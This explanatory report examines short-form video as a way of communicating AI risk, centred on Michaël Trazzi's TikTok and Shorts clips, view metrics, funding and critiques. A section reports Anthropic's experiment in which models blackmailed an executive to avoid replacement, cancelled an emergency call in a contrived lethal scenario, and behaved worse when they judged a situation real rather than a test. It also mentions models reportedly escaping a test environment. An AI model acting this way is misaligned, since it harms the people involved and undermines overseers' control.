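# Short-form video on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and X for communicating AI risk

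## How short video works and how Michaël Trazzi came to post AI clips

Short-form video is vertical video, usually from ten seconds to about three minutes long, that viewers watch one after another in a scrolling feed. TikTok is the best-known platform for it, YouTube has a version called YouTube Shorts, and X mixes short videos with written posts. Since 2025, some people worried about AI risk (here, the danger that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction) have used short videos to reach people who do not read research papers. Most of those people also do not watch long-form video (podcasts and explainers, from ten minutes to several hours long, that viewers have to choose for themselves).

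The best documented case is Michaël Trazzi, a French podcast host who began posting daily clips about AI on TikTok and YouTube in the summer of 2025. A clip is a short extract from a longer interview or talk, with captions and framing added. Trazzi raised money publicly and posted his figures as he went, so supporters and critics could argue over specific numbers. Nearly all of those figures are view counts, and each platform defines a view differently.

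### How a feed picks videos

When a person opens TikTok, a video starts playing, and each swipe brings the next. Software called a recommendation algorithm chooses all the videos for each user, mainly based on how people have reacted to earlier ones. TikTok describes this as a series of steps. The system first retrieves a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. For each one, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, share it, comment on it, finish it, skip it or spend a certain amount of time on it. It combines these estimates into a score and sorts the videos from high to low. Finally, it replaces any that are too similar to their neighbors, for instance because they use the same sound.

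TikTok (2023) said, for example, that it gives more weight to whether a user watches a longer video to the end than to whether the user lives in the same country as the creator. The company also said that neither an account's follower count nor its past hits are a direct factor. A nearly unknown account can therefore reach a large audience with a single video. Trazzi had about 2,000 followers in August 2025, after a month in which his TikTok clips drew roughly a million views.

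In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, outside researchers Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how much watching affects the feed. In January and February 2025, they ran pairs of automated accounts, usually for four sessions of 250 videos each. One account in each pair was a control, and the other showed an interest by watching certain videos for longer, liking them or following their creators. Watching changed the feed more than liking or following did, whereas earlier audits had found following to be the strongest signal. Playing only part of a video had little effect, but playing it four times had a strong effect. The comparison with likes is uncertain because the records the team later requested from TikTok lacked the likes and follows of most of the accounts, which had all used the website instead of the phone app. The results also varied with the measure of similarity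 the team chose.

That experiment concerns the watcher's own feed. Outsiders know how a video spreads from its first viewers to strangers mainly from the companies' own descriptions. TikTok says it draws on the reactions of users with similar tastes. YouTube says it looks at whether people chose to watch a video or ignored it, whether they kept watching, and whether they enjoyed it. Both systems depend heavily on retention, the share of viewers still watching at a given point in a video. If most of the early viewers swipe away at once, the software is unlikely to predict that the next person will stay, so it ranks the video lower.

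The opening seconds matter most. People watching a long-form video have usually read its title, looked at its thumbnail and clicked, whereas viewers scrolling a feed haven't chosen the video and can leave with one swipe. YouTube advises creators that people decide in the first few seconds whether to keep watching, so editors have a strong incentive to open with the most arresting sentence in an interview, wherever it originally came.

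The three platforms have similar video players but distribute videos differently. On TikTok the feed is the home screen, and most users spend most of their time there. Shorts are part of a much larger video site, where they also appear in search results, on the homepage and among a viewer's subscriptions. ETCentric's *YouTube Unravels Shorts, Demystifying Discovery Algorithm* (2023) reports a YouTube product manager's observation that people swipe through hundreds of Shorts, but see ten or twenty ordinary videos and have to click on one. According to the description X (2026) published with its feed code, the "For You" feed combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere, and a single model ranks them all. An existing following therefore helps a new video find viewers on X, whereas TikTok says a following does not directly help there. Trazzi's published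 totals cover only TikTok and YouTube.

### What counts as a view

Before March 31, 2025, YouTube counted a view of a Short only after it had played for a certain number of seconds. Since then, YouTube has counted every time a Short starts to play or replays, with no minimum watch time. It still shows creators the older measure in their private analytics, under the name "engaged views". An engaged view means that the viewer stayed past the initial seconds, and YouTube specifies in its rules on creators' earnings that loops don't count. YouTube still pays creators for Shorts based on engaged views.

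For seventeen months this rule applied only to Shorts. YouTube (2026) extended it to every format from August 24, 2026, so a long-form video that autoplays on the home page or under a resting cursor also earns a view from its first frame. In 2025, a Short earned a view even from someone who swiped past it immediately, and a long-form video did not, so raw view counts from that year overstate the audience for Shorts relative to long-form videos.

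*'Views May Be Higher'* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the March 2025 change brought the way YouTube counted views into line with TikTok and Instagram.

X counts views of a post separately from views of the video in it. The public number beneath a post is for post views. X's *About view counts* explains that any logged-in person who sees the post adds to this number, including the author, and that the same person can be counted more than once. X's *Media Studio Analytics* defines a video view as at least two seconds of watching with at least half of the player on the screen. That is stricter than the definition TikTok or YouTube Shorts uses, but the video count is less visible, and someone quoting "views on X" may well mean post views.

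These figures count views, not people. In his funding proposal, Trazzi described "reaching more than 1M people", but the underlying figure was a million views, some of which will have been replays or the same person seeing several clips. All of his 2025 totals date from after YouTube's change, so they record how often a clip began to play. He did not publish the number of engaged views, so outsiders can't tell how many viewers heard a full sentence.

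### From The Inside View to other people's interviews

Before he turned to short video, Trazzi was already hosting The Inside View, a podcast of long interviews about existential risk from AI. *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025) describes him as a former AI safety researcher from Saint-Cloud, outside Paris. He describes the podcast as a place for people to discuss their "inside views", which are predictions made from the details of a problem rather than from how similar cases turned out before. His guests have included alignment researchers such as Neel Nanda and David Krueger, and people who work on AI governance, such as Katja Grace and Holly Elmore.

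Between June 2022 and July 2025 he also filmed and edited about 20 short videos on subjects such as AI policy and protests. In the same years he directed a documentary on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Trazzi hosts a podcast, The Inside View, but the clips he posted came from interviews that other people had recorded. By his own account, he started using them because he was trying to publish one TikTok a day and ran out of footage. He found that they reached far more viewers than the videos he had shot himself, so he switched to posting clips. In his proposal and updates on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and question applicants in public, he named the speakers in his most successful clips and attributed none of the clips to The Inside View.

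The speakers were mostly famous. In his plan, Trazzi named Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI; OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever; the technology critic Tristan Harris; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who has argued longest that advanced AI would kill everyone. He gave priority to clips that were wholly about safety and had a chance of spreading, such as Harris on tests in which Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail (176,000 views) or the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on how fast AI might take off (55,000). He added clips that touched on safety indirectly, like one of Sutskever on AI doing all human jobs (156,000), and some that showed only that AI is a big deal. The most watched example he listed was in this last group, a clip of Altman explaining that ChatGPT logs are not private in a lawsuit (600,000). The channel's total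 views therefore include views of clips that made no argument about AI risk.

When a donor asked whether posting one to three clips a day was really full-time work, Trazzi set out his routine:

1. He spends five to six hours going through several podcasts in search of the best passages, most of which he never posts. New interviews come first, because he expects the algorithm to push a clip harder if it appears soon after the original.
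2. He cuts three to five candidates.
3. Editing and uploading take another two to three hours. He reframes a horizontal picture for a vertical screen by changing its scale, position and background, tries out different captions, repairs the sound and the subtitles, upscales the image, and checks the result on different devices.
4. He posts the best one to three. In his view TikTok's algorithm favors accounts that post no more than three times a day, so a weak clip would use up one of a few places.

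The craft lies mostly in selecting from other people's words. Trazzi chooses which forty seconds of a two-hour conversation a stranger will hear and the caption shown over them. He described this as amplifying people who do original work but have not looked for the passages in it that would spread.

### The grant and the figures

In August 2025 Trazzi asked Manifund's donors for $40,000 in salary to keep posting for the remaining 20 weeks of the year. Some donors disputed the rate of $2,000 a week. If he raised less, he would work for proportionally fewer weeks. He later lowered the goal to $29,700 because other funders would take over when the Manifund money ran out.

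He based his view targets on recent results. Over the previous four weeks his clips had drawn 1.3 million views on the two platforms, or 325,000 a week, which would add up to 6.5 million over 20 weeks. In the most recent two weeks they had drawn a million, and that pace would bring 10 million, his best case. An earlier version of the projections was off by a factor of two, and he corrected it publicly within days. He also aimed for 15,000 followers.

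He then reported two fortnights of results. The cost column below divides the $2,000 weekly rate by the weekly views.

| | Views | Views per week | Cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base target, 20 weeks | 6.5 million | 325,000 | $6.15 |
| Best-case target, 20 weeks | 10 million | 500,000 | $4.00 |
| August 10–23, 2025 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | $1.54 |
| August 24–September 7, 2025 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million | $1.67 |

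Trazzi was well ahead of his best case, though he wrote after each fortnight that he was on track for it. His clips got 5 million views over the two fortnights, half of the best-case total in a fifth of the time. In the second fortnight, each thousand views cost about $1.70, compared with the $4 he had advertised. By early September he had 18,000 followers on TikTok, more than the target for the whole grant.

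Nearly half of the first fortnight's 2.6 million views came from one clip, in which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicts what AI will do over the next year or two. It had 1.2 million views, while a clip of Yudkowsky saying that nobody will solve the alignment problem in the next couple of years had 68,000. Views in the second fortnight seem less concentrated. They split evenly between YouTube and TikTok, and the largest clip Trazzi highlighted, on why workers who lose their jobs to AI will not be able to retrain, had 300,000. Trazzi told donors to expect this pattern, since a few clips account for most of the value and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. Because results are this uneven, four weeks is a short record. Without the Schmidt clip, the first fortnight would still have averaged about 700,000 views a week, above the best-case pace, but a run of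 weeks with no hit could have looked quite different.

It is unknown whether such a run happened. As of June 2026, Trazzi's latest update on the grant page was the one for September 7, 2025. There is no final count to compare with the target of 6.5 to 10 million, and no reported cost for any of the later clips.

By then he had turned his attention to protest. Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, shared Trazzi's announcement, dated within the second fortnight, that he was on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, later announced marches in San Francisco in March, July and September 2026. The first two called on the heads of the leading AI companies to say they would stop developing more powerful models if every other major developer did the same, and the third asked the city to enforce a pause.

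## The case for short video: new audiences and repeated exposure

While asking for the grant in August 2025, Trazzi argued for making short clips because young people get their information from feeds, and most people who explain AI risk on video miss them by making long YouTube videos. He put TikTok's audience in Britain and the United States at 150 million. He also thought that people need to meet the arguments about AI risk several times, from different sources, before they take them in. Short clips can supply the early encounters, and the recommendation algorithm will show interested viewers more of the same without their having to click on anything. Trazzi (2025) wrote in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* that he most hoped to reach future AI safety workers this way.

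### Where young people get their news

Surveys support the claim about young people, though TikTok is only one of several places they get news. *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 US adults from late August 2026. Of those aged 18 to 29, 43% said they regularly got news on Instagram, 40% on Facebook, and 39% each on YouTube and TikTok. *TikTok Just Beat YouTube and Instagram as the Top News Source* (Small, 2025) shows TikTok slightly ahead a year earlier, with 43% against 40 or 41% for the other three. Gaps this small could be due to chance, but TikTok's longer-term growth is clear. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the share of under-30s who regularly get news there rose from 9% in 2020 to 32% in 2023 and has stayed near 40% since 2024.

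International figures show a similar pattern. According to Press Gazette's (2026) summary of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 52% of people aged 18 to 24 named social media, video platforms or AI chatbots as their main source of news. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, also found that 51% of that age group pay attention to individual news creators on these platforms, more than pay attention to traditional news brands there. This helps someone who posts alone. But both organizations asked about platforms, not short-form video specifically, so a person who gets news on YouTube may be watching two-hour podcasts there.

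Trazzi's own TikTok audience was older than he had expected. In a September 2025 comment under Abramovitch and Austin's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), which ranked AI safety channels by what they achieved per dollar, he reported that 88% of his viewers were over 25 and 61% were over 35. Pew's numbers make this less surprising, at least for the third of his audience that lived in the US. Under-30s are about a fifth of American adults, so if 39% of them and 20% of all adults regularly get news on TikTok, about 60% of the adults who do are 30 or older.

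An audience of that age is a poor fit for recruiting students but may suit other aims. Cameron Holmes, commenting on Trazzi's post, expected most of the benefit to come from public awareness. He guessed that 10,000 people who know enough about AI safety to consider it when voting might be worth about as much as one more person working on it full time.

Trazzi's own example also weakened the recruiting argument. He had named Alice Blair, who left MIT to become a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, as the kind of person he wanted to reach. Blair replied that TikTok would never have worked. Blair had not used it, and had been reading LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, well before hearing of TikTok. Blair added that many of the most self-directed people deliberately avoid such feeds.

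Trazzi agreed that the people he wanted to reach were more likely to be on platforms with less noise. But he said that most AI safety outreach, including long YouTube videos, also misses people who avoid social media entirely, so they are no argument against short video in particular. YouTube and Instagram push short videos to users who came for something else, and people who watch them talk to friends who don't. He also recalled the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel crediting short-form video with 30% of his podcast's growth. Trazzi said the key question was whether people who watch short videos would have found the long ones anyway. He conceded that many of the promising viewers probably watch YouTube too, and he had no figures to settle the question. Blair still thought the field was fairly neglected.

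### How much of the AI content in feeds is about extinction

The political scientist Andy Hall (2026), in *Memes > Doom*, offers a way to check how neglected it is. In June 2026 he published an analysis of roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from that year, which together had more than 2 billion views. He and his collaborators:

1. searched for videos matching keywords that suggest positive or negative feelings about AI;
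2. transcribed them with Whisper, a speech recognition program;
3. had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, filter the videos for relevance and stance, recheck them more strictly, and assign each one a topic from a fixed list;
4. weighted each topic by views.

Videos that adopt AI outnumbered videos that resist it by about 3 to 1. The most common adopting videos were memes and visual effects (43%), followed by career and productivity tips (25%). Among the resisting videos, the most common topic was the theft of creative work (22%), followed by deepfakes and misinformation (19%). Existential risk was the topic of 8%, slightly more than data centers and energy use (6%).

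If resisting videos are a quarter of the total, and 8% of those are about existential risk, then about 2% of all the videos are about existential risk. Out of 2 billion views, that share would be about 40 million views.

The 3-to-1 ratio is rough. It depends partly on the keywords, since a calm explainer that matched none of them never entered the sample. Hall used hand-checked samples to set the models' confidence threshold, but he doesn't give error rates or make clear whether the ratio counts videos or views. One reader pointed out that he measured what creators thought, not how viewers reacted, so a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" would still count as adoption. Another doubted that AI memes belong on the positive side. Without them, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1, and the share for existential risk rises to only 3%.

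A topic can get a small share of views even when many people make videos about it, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean the topic is neglected. Hall's examples suggest that creators were already covering existential risk by 2026. Many of the most popular videos on the subject were clips of Hinton and other well-known figures, or summaries of their views, which is very close to what Trazzi was making. The category also included a TikTok that AI safety groups would not consider helpful, which warned that AI can be "very demonic".

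### Progressive exposure

Trazzi used the term "progressive exposure" for the idea that people take up AI risk arguments after encountering them many times from different sources. He considered this more important than getting viewers to click on links. He wrote that most people who ended up working on AI safety needed several such encounters before they did anything, so even a viewer who scrolls on has had one.

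Trazzi's evidence was his own experience with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems speed up AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. He first heard Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander discuss it on Patel's podcast. Then he read the full text while listening to the audio version and picked up details he had missed. Two long YouTube videos made the story more vivid, one with animation and music and the other with a board game. He absorbed more of it while cutting clips from Kokotajlo's interviews.

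The example is good evidence that repetition helped one person. It is weaker evidence for short video, because Trazzi chose the first four encounters himself, each was long, and he saw the short version only as its editor. He cited no survey of how people came to work on AI safety. A stranger who comes across a forty-second clip of Kokotajlo in a feed has not chosen it, and may not remember it by the time the next one appears.

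A former communications director of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, defends repetition on different grounds in a funding proposal on Manifund. He argues that polls already show the public believes the danger is real and distrusts the companies. Explaining the threat is therefore often a matter of reminding people what they already think, and the aim is for them to encounter the subject more times a day. Short video suits this aim because fifteen seconds can be enough for a reminder, though probably not for an argument about why advanced AI might escape control. His case depends on the polls being right about what people believe.

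Both versions depend on the feed continuing to show people videos on the subject. The audit by Mosnar and colleagues gives some support for this, since watching a video changed what their test accounts saw next. But the feed selects videos that its software rates as similar, and these need not be about AI risk. Someone who watches Altman talk about ChatGPT may next see job-hunting tips or AI-generated dancing pandas, and by Hall's figures there are far more videos of that kind. Trazzi relied partly on his own channel to keep the subject in viewers' feeds. By August 2025, about 50,000 people, 3 to 4% of viewers, had liked, shared, commented or followed, and he expected TikTok to keep showing them his videos, including the ones about safety.

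### Three tiers of clips

That expectation is why he posted clips that had little to do with safety. When donors asked what messages he wanted to spread, he sorted his clips into three tiers on his Manifund page, *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, with examples and view counts for each.

| Tier | Examples | Views | Share of the five clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully about safety | Harris on AI blackmail tests (176,000), Kokotajlo on fast takeoff (55,000) | 231,000 | 17% |
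| Partly or indirectly about safety | Altman on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users (400,000), Sutskever on AI doing all jobs (156,000) | 556,000 | 40% |
| "AI is a big deal" | Altman on the privacy of ChatGPT logs (600,000) | 600,000 | 43% |

Trazzi meant the middle tier to make viewers more receptive to later safety messages, and the broadest clips to bring in still more people.

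The shares in the table cover only five clips that Trazzi picked to illustrate the tiers, and he published no breakdown for the whole channel. Still, clips that had less to do with safety tended to draw larger audiences. Nathan Metzger, who otherwise liked the project, objected that some of the most watched clips barely touched on AI safety and that none asked viewers to do something specific, such as email a representative. Trazzi replied that such requests reduce a video's reach on TikTok because people leave instead of watching again.

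His later updates show how much the balance can depend on a single clip. Trazzi highlighted eight clips from the first four weeks of the grant, with 1.9 million views between them, but didn't assign them to tiers. If only the clips of Harris (109,000) and Yudkowsky (68,000) count as fully about safety, that tier had 9% of the views. But the Schmidt clip, with 1.2 million, included a passage on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which is central to many arguments about losing control. Counting it as a safety clip raises the share to 72%. We can't tell from the view count whether people who watched the Schmidt clip came away worried or merely impressed.

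### From one channel to a fellowship

Austin Chen, who gave Trazzi a small donation, asked how far anyone can shape a story by picking clips instead of making something new. Trazzi agreed that he would need original material to shape it deeply. Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco program that trains people to make original material.

Its first cohort ran from January to March 2026, with 11 fellows chosen from more than 150 applicants. In eight weeks, they produced over 260 pieces of content and drew an estimated 7 million views, according to the program's other founder, Akshyae Singh (2026), in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*. Singh's best example of growth is Mateus De Sousa, whose average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. Trazzi was also a fellow, though Singh highlights a protest that Trazzi organized.

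The fellows' seven million views in eight weeks average about 875,000 a week for the whole group. Trazzi alone had reported at least 1.2 million a week in August and early September 2025. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fellows, because several started with small followings and their total includes long YouTube videos, which people had to choose to watch. Still, it suggests that his numbers were unusual and that donors shouldn't expect the next person to repeat them.

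The organizers chose 14 people from hundreds of applicants for the second cohort, scheduled for September 7 to November 15, 2026. Many already had careers in media, including a former CNBC correspondent and a video journalist who had worked for the BBC and CNN. Their plans included short explainers of research papers, interviews with strangers on the street, and long technical videos. Trazzi's claim that hardly anyone was making short videos about AI safety was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is now.

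### Short video on X

There is much less evidence for X. The former PauseAI communications director posts short videos there as well as on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and says several have passed a million views across the four. His figures for the most recent month omit X and show 372,000 views on Instagram, 23,000 on YouTube and 21,000 on TikTok. Nearly nine in ten of those views came from Instagram, which Trazzi had not yet started using when he applied for his grant. X also has a smaller news audience than the other platforms. In Pew's 2026 survey, 10% of US adults, and 18% of those under 30, regularly got news there.

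The post about AI risk that spread furthest on X was plain text. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a seven-post thread that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the first post had more than 150 million views, as Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Post views aren't directly comparable to video views, but the message clearly reached well beyond people who follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take it seriously, and a friend of Forlini's who reports on the arts asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. Forlini complained that Coxon had no answer for the friend. He gave no specific evidence of wrongdoing and appealed mainly to other AI researchers.

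Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignation posts that gave similar warnings, and attributes the difference in reach mainly to timing. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. By September 2026, most Americans opposed new data centers near them, and OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment that summer. Senior safety researchers at Anthropic also publicly backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg adds that once a post is visible enough, people may repeat it because others do, whether or not it is true.

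Lichtenberg describes an audience prepared by news events and local fights over data centers. Years of earlier warnings, including clips, may also have prepared it, as a supporter of progressive exposure could argue, but there is no count of how many of Coxon's readers had ever seen a short video about AI risk.

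## The case against short video: oversimplification, sensationalism and paid messages

People who object to short videos about AI risk usually complain that a clip may leave out the conditions that make a claim true, that the feed may reward whoever sounds most alarming, or that a creator may be reading lines somebody else paid for. All three complaints also apply to long-form video, and some of the best-documented cases come from it.

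### What a retelling of the blackmail experiment loses

*Agentic misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is a useful test of the complaint about oversimplification because Tristan Harris and other popular speakers have retold it to large audiences. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an email agent at an invented company that could read everyone's mail and send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace Alex that same day and was having an affair. In the main version, the researchers had also told Alex to serve American interests, and the emails showed the company moving away from that goal. The researchers never told any model to blackmail anyone.

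They ran each model 100 times, and then repeated the test with less pressure. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Blackmail with replacement threat and conflicting goals | With replacement threat only | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
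| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they removed the models' other options. In the scenario, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and Kyle's likely successors shared his views. Anthropic acknowledged that this forced a choice between failure and harm. It added that putting all the important facts side by side may have encouraged the models to use them, and that it knew of no case of this misbehavior in real use.

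Other results make the experiment harder to dismiss. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. Instructing it not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate in the main experiment from 96% to 37%, which is still high. However, all 16 models date from June 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe the systems people use in late 2026.

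A creator with one minute might reduce all this to "Claude blackmailed an executive in 96% of tests to avoid being shut down." That is accurate, and it keeps the most surprising part, that a model would try blackmail at all. But it leaves out that the test closed off the model's alternatives, that no blackmail occurred in the control runs, and that some models rarely or never resorted to it. A viewer could easily conclude that Claude threatens its customers. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese essay on who is manufacturing anxiety about AI, argues that headlines and short videos left out the conditions in this way, though it doesn't cite a particular video.

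Lack of time is only part of the explanation. This version takes about twenty seconds to read aloud: "Researchers put 16 AI models in a made-up company and made blackmail look like the only way to avoid being replaced. All but one tried it at least once. When nothing threatened the models or their goals, none of them did."

That is a summary, but most short versions of long videos aren't. *Lotus* (2025), a paper on software for shortening videos, compares 20 long YouTube videos with the Shorts their creators made from them. The originals averaged about 18 minutes and the Shorts 47.5 seconds. Thirteen of the Shorts showed one engaging or memorable moment, and seven combined passages from across the video into a summary. In an interview, a striking result and its conditions may be several minutes apart, so a clip of one moment can easily leave out the conditions.

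A clip can oversimplify even when it carries the expert's own words. Viewers of Trazzi's clip about the blackmail results heard Harris himself, but Harris was retelling an experiment he didn't run, and the editor decided where his account started and stopped. Answering Austin Chen's question on Manifund about selecting clips, Trazzi described his work as finding the important message in a raw interview that would resonate most with a particular audience, and packaging it for a particular algorithm. An editor who selects for resonance will tend to cut qualifications.

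### What people learn from short science videos

Experiments on topics other than AI risk suggest that people may remember less from short videos than from a longer one. Petrova (2026), in *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*, describes studies by Meiting Wei, Guang-Heng Dong and colleagues. They showed one group of students ten minutes of a travel documentary and another group five to seven short clips separated by silent filler shots. The clips contained the same facts and the same number of spoken words as the longer video. In the first experiment, 180 students thought they were taking a break and then got a surprise quiz, and the clip group scored lower. In the second, 185 students knew that a test was coming, and the clip group still did worse and forgot a larger share overnight.

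This comparison is fair for a teacher choosing between formats. It is less relevant to someone scrolling TikTok, who would otherwise probably have watched a clip about something else rather than a ten-minute documentary on AI.

False confidence may be a bigger problem. *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, a 2025 paper from the University of Cologne, tested 179 people who each received four animated summaries of scientific studies. Some got plain-language summaries and others got versions of the original abstracts. The plain versions were easier to understand, but people also found them more credible and felt more able to evaluate the research themselves. Showing people a video beforehand to counter this bias made no difference. The extra credibility is harmless when a summary is accurate, but worrying when a clip leaves out the conditions under which a finding holds, because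 viewers still feel they understand it.

There is some evidence that giving viewers a task reduces this overconfidence. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, studied physics explainers, a type of video that usually lasts six to nine minutes. In an experiment with 244 students, some only watched the video, while others also had to apply its content to a new situation. The task considerably reduced overconfidence immediately afterward (by 0.69 standard deviations). In a second experiment, with 175 students, simple recall questions worked about as well over the long term. Students who knew less to begin with were more likely to overestimate their understanding. Many people who come across AI risk in a feed know little about it, and the next video starts before they have had any reason to check what they understood.

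Short videos can still teach. In an experiment with TikTok videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, *Misinformation mayhem* found that misinformation lowered college students' knowledge while raising their confidence, but accurate videos raised both. Marx and König, in *Comparing the effectiveness of animated videos and talking‐head videos in science communication*, concluded from an experiment with a representative German sample that both formats can convey nutrition facts. Neither experiment used videos about AI, but they suggest that a clip's accuracy matters at least as much as its length.

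### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, also made a video about the Anthropic experiment. He told an audience of creators in Berkeley that it flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported the story in April 2026. The video was an ordinary YouTube video, not a Short, so viewers saw the title before choosing to watch. In a feed, the opening line and on-screen caption largely take the title's place in persuading people to watch.

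The title, Spartz's most successful, had some basis. In one scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services. When the models were threatened with replacement and had conflicting goals, seven of the ten for which Anthropic reported results cancelled the call in more than half of the runs. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65%. But this was the least realistic part of the report. The researchers called the scenario "extremely contrived" and included it to find out whether the models had any limits.

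A single video is weak evidence about the effect of titles, since other things may have helped it spread. Still, creators have a clear incentive to use stronger titles. In a comment on Manifund defending Trazzi's grant, Spartz said that a video 10% better than its competitors may get ten times as many views. If he's right, replacing one word in a title with a stronger one can add more views than weeks of careful research, and a creator who refuses may lose most of the audience.

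Spartz has since moved further toward storytelling, with videos about ways superhuman AI could take over the world. He defends this by saying that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research nonprofit Palisade Research, said at the same event that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people, but strangers in bars and Ubers want to hear more when he tells them "I think we might all die." For someone who sincerely believes that, saying it plainly is more honest than hiding it behind jargon, but this defense is weaker for a title chosen because an accurate one failed.

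Other critics think the message itself is misleading. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. According to Fortune (2026), the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation thread by accusing him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and she expected such general alarm to lead to "terrible policy". Coxon's thread was text, and a thirty-second video has even less room for specifics.

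Alarming messages about AI can also do serious political damage. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The attack gave AI companies an argument against their critics, although the post doesn't show that the book caused it, let alone that any short video did.

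Some groups that want stronger AI governance doubt that alarm works. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect a distant danger to their own lives. Messages about nearer harms, such as losing a job, raise concern more. If this is right, an alarming video may get millions of views and still do little to mobilize the public.

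### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The most common criticism from outside the AI safety movement is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, has called the supposed apocalypse a ghost story used to "hijack attention" from the problems that regulation needs to solve.

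*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and helping companies steer discussion toward the future. The paper questions each step of this argument. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and it could also explain the growing concern about existential risk. The paper also finds that companies are very worried about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which makes it less likely that they are using talk of extinction as a distraction.

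*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms stayed higher than concern about existential ones.

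One result did point toward crowding out. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of scrolling, and they can't show whether lawmakers or journalists have less time for present harms as a result. By Andy Hall's count, existential risk took up far less space in feeds than the theft of creative work.

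### Who pays for the message

AI safety groups openly fund videos about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the issue, launched a digital media accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. Its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported on sponsorships by ControlAI, a British nonprofit. Videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's channel SciShow got 1.8 million. These were YouTube collaborations, not TikToks, but the difference in views shows why an organization would rather pay an established creator than build its own audience.

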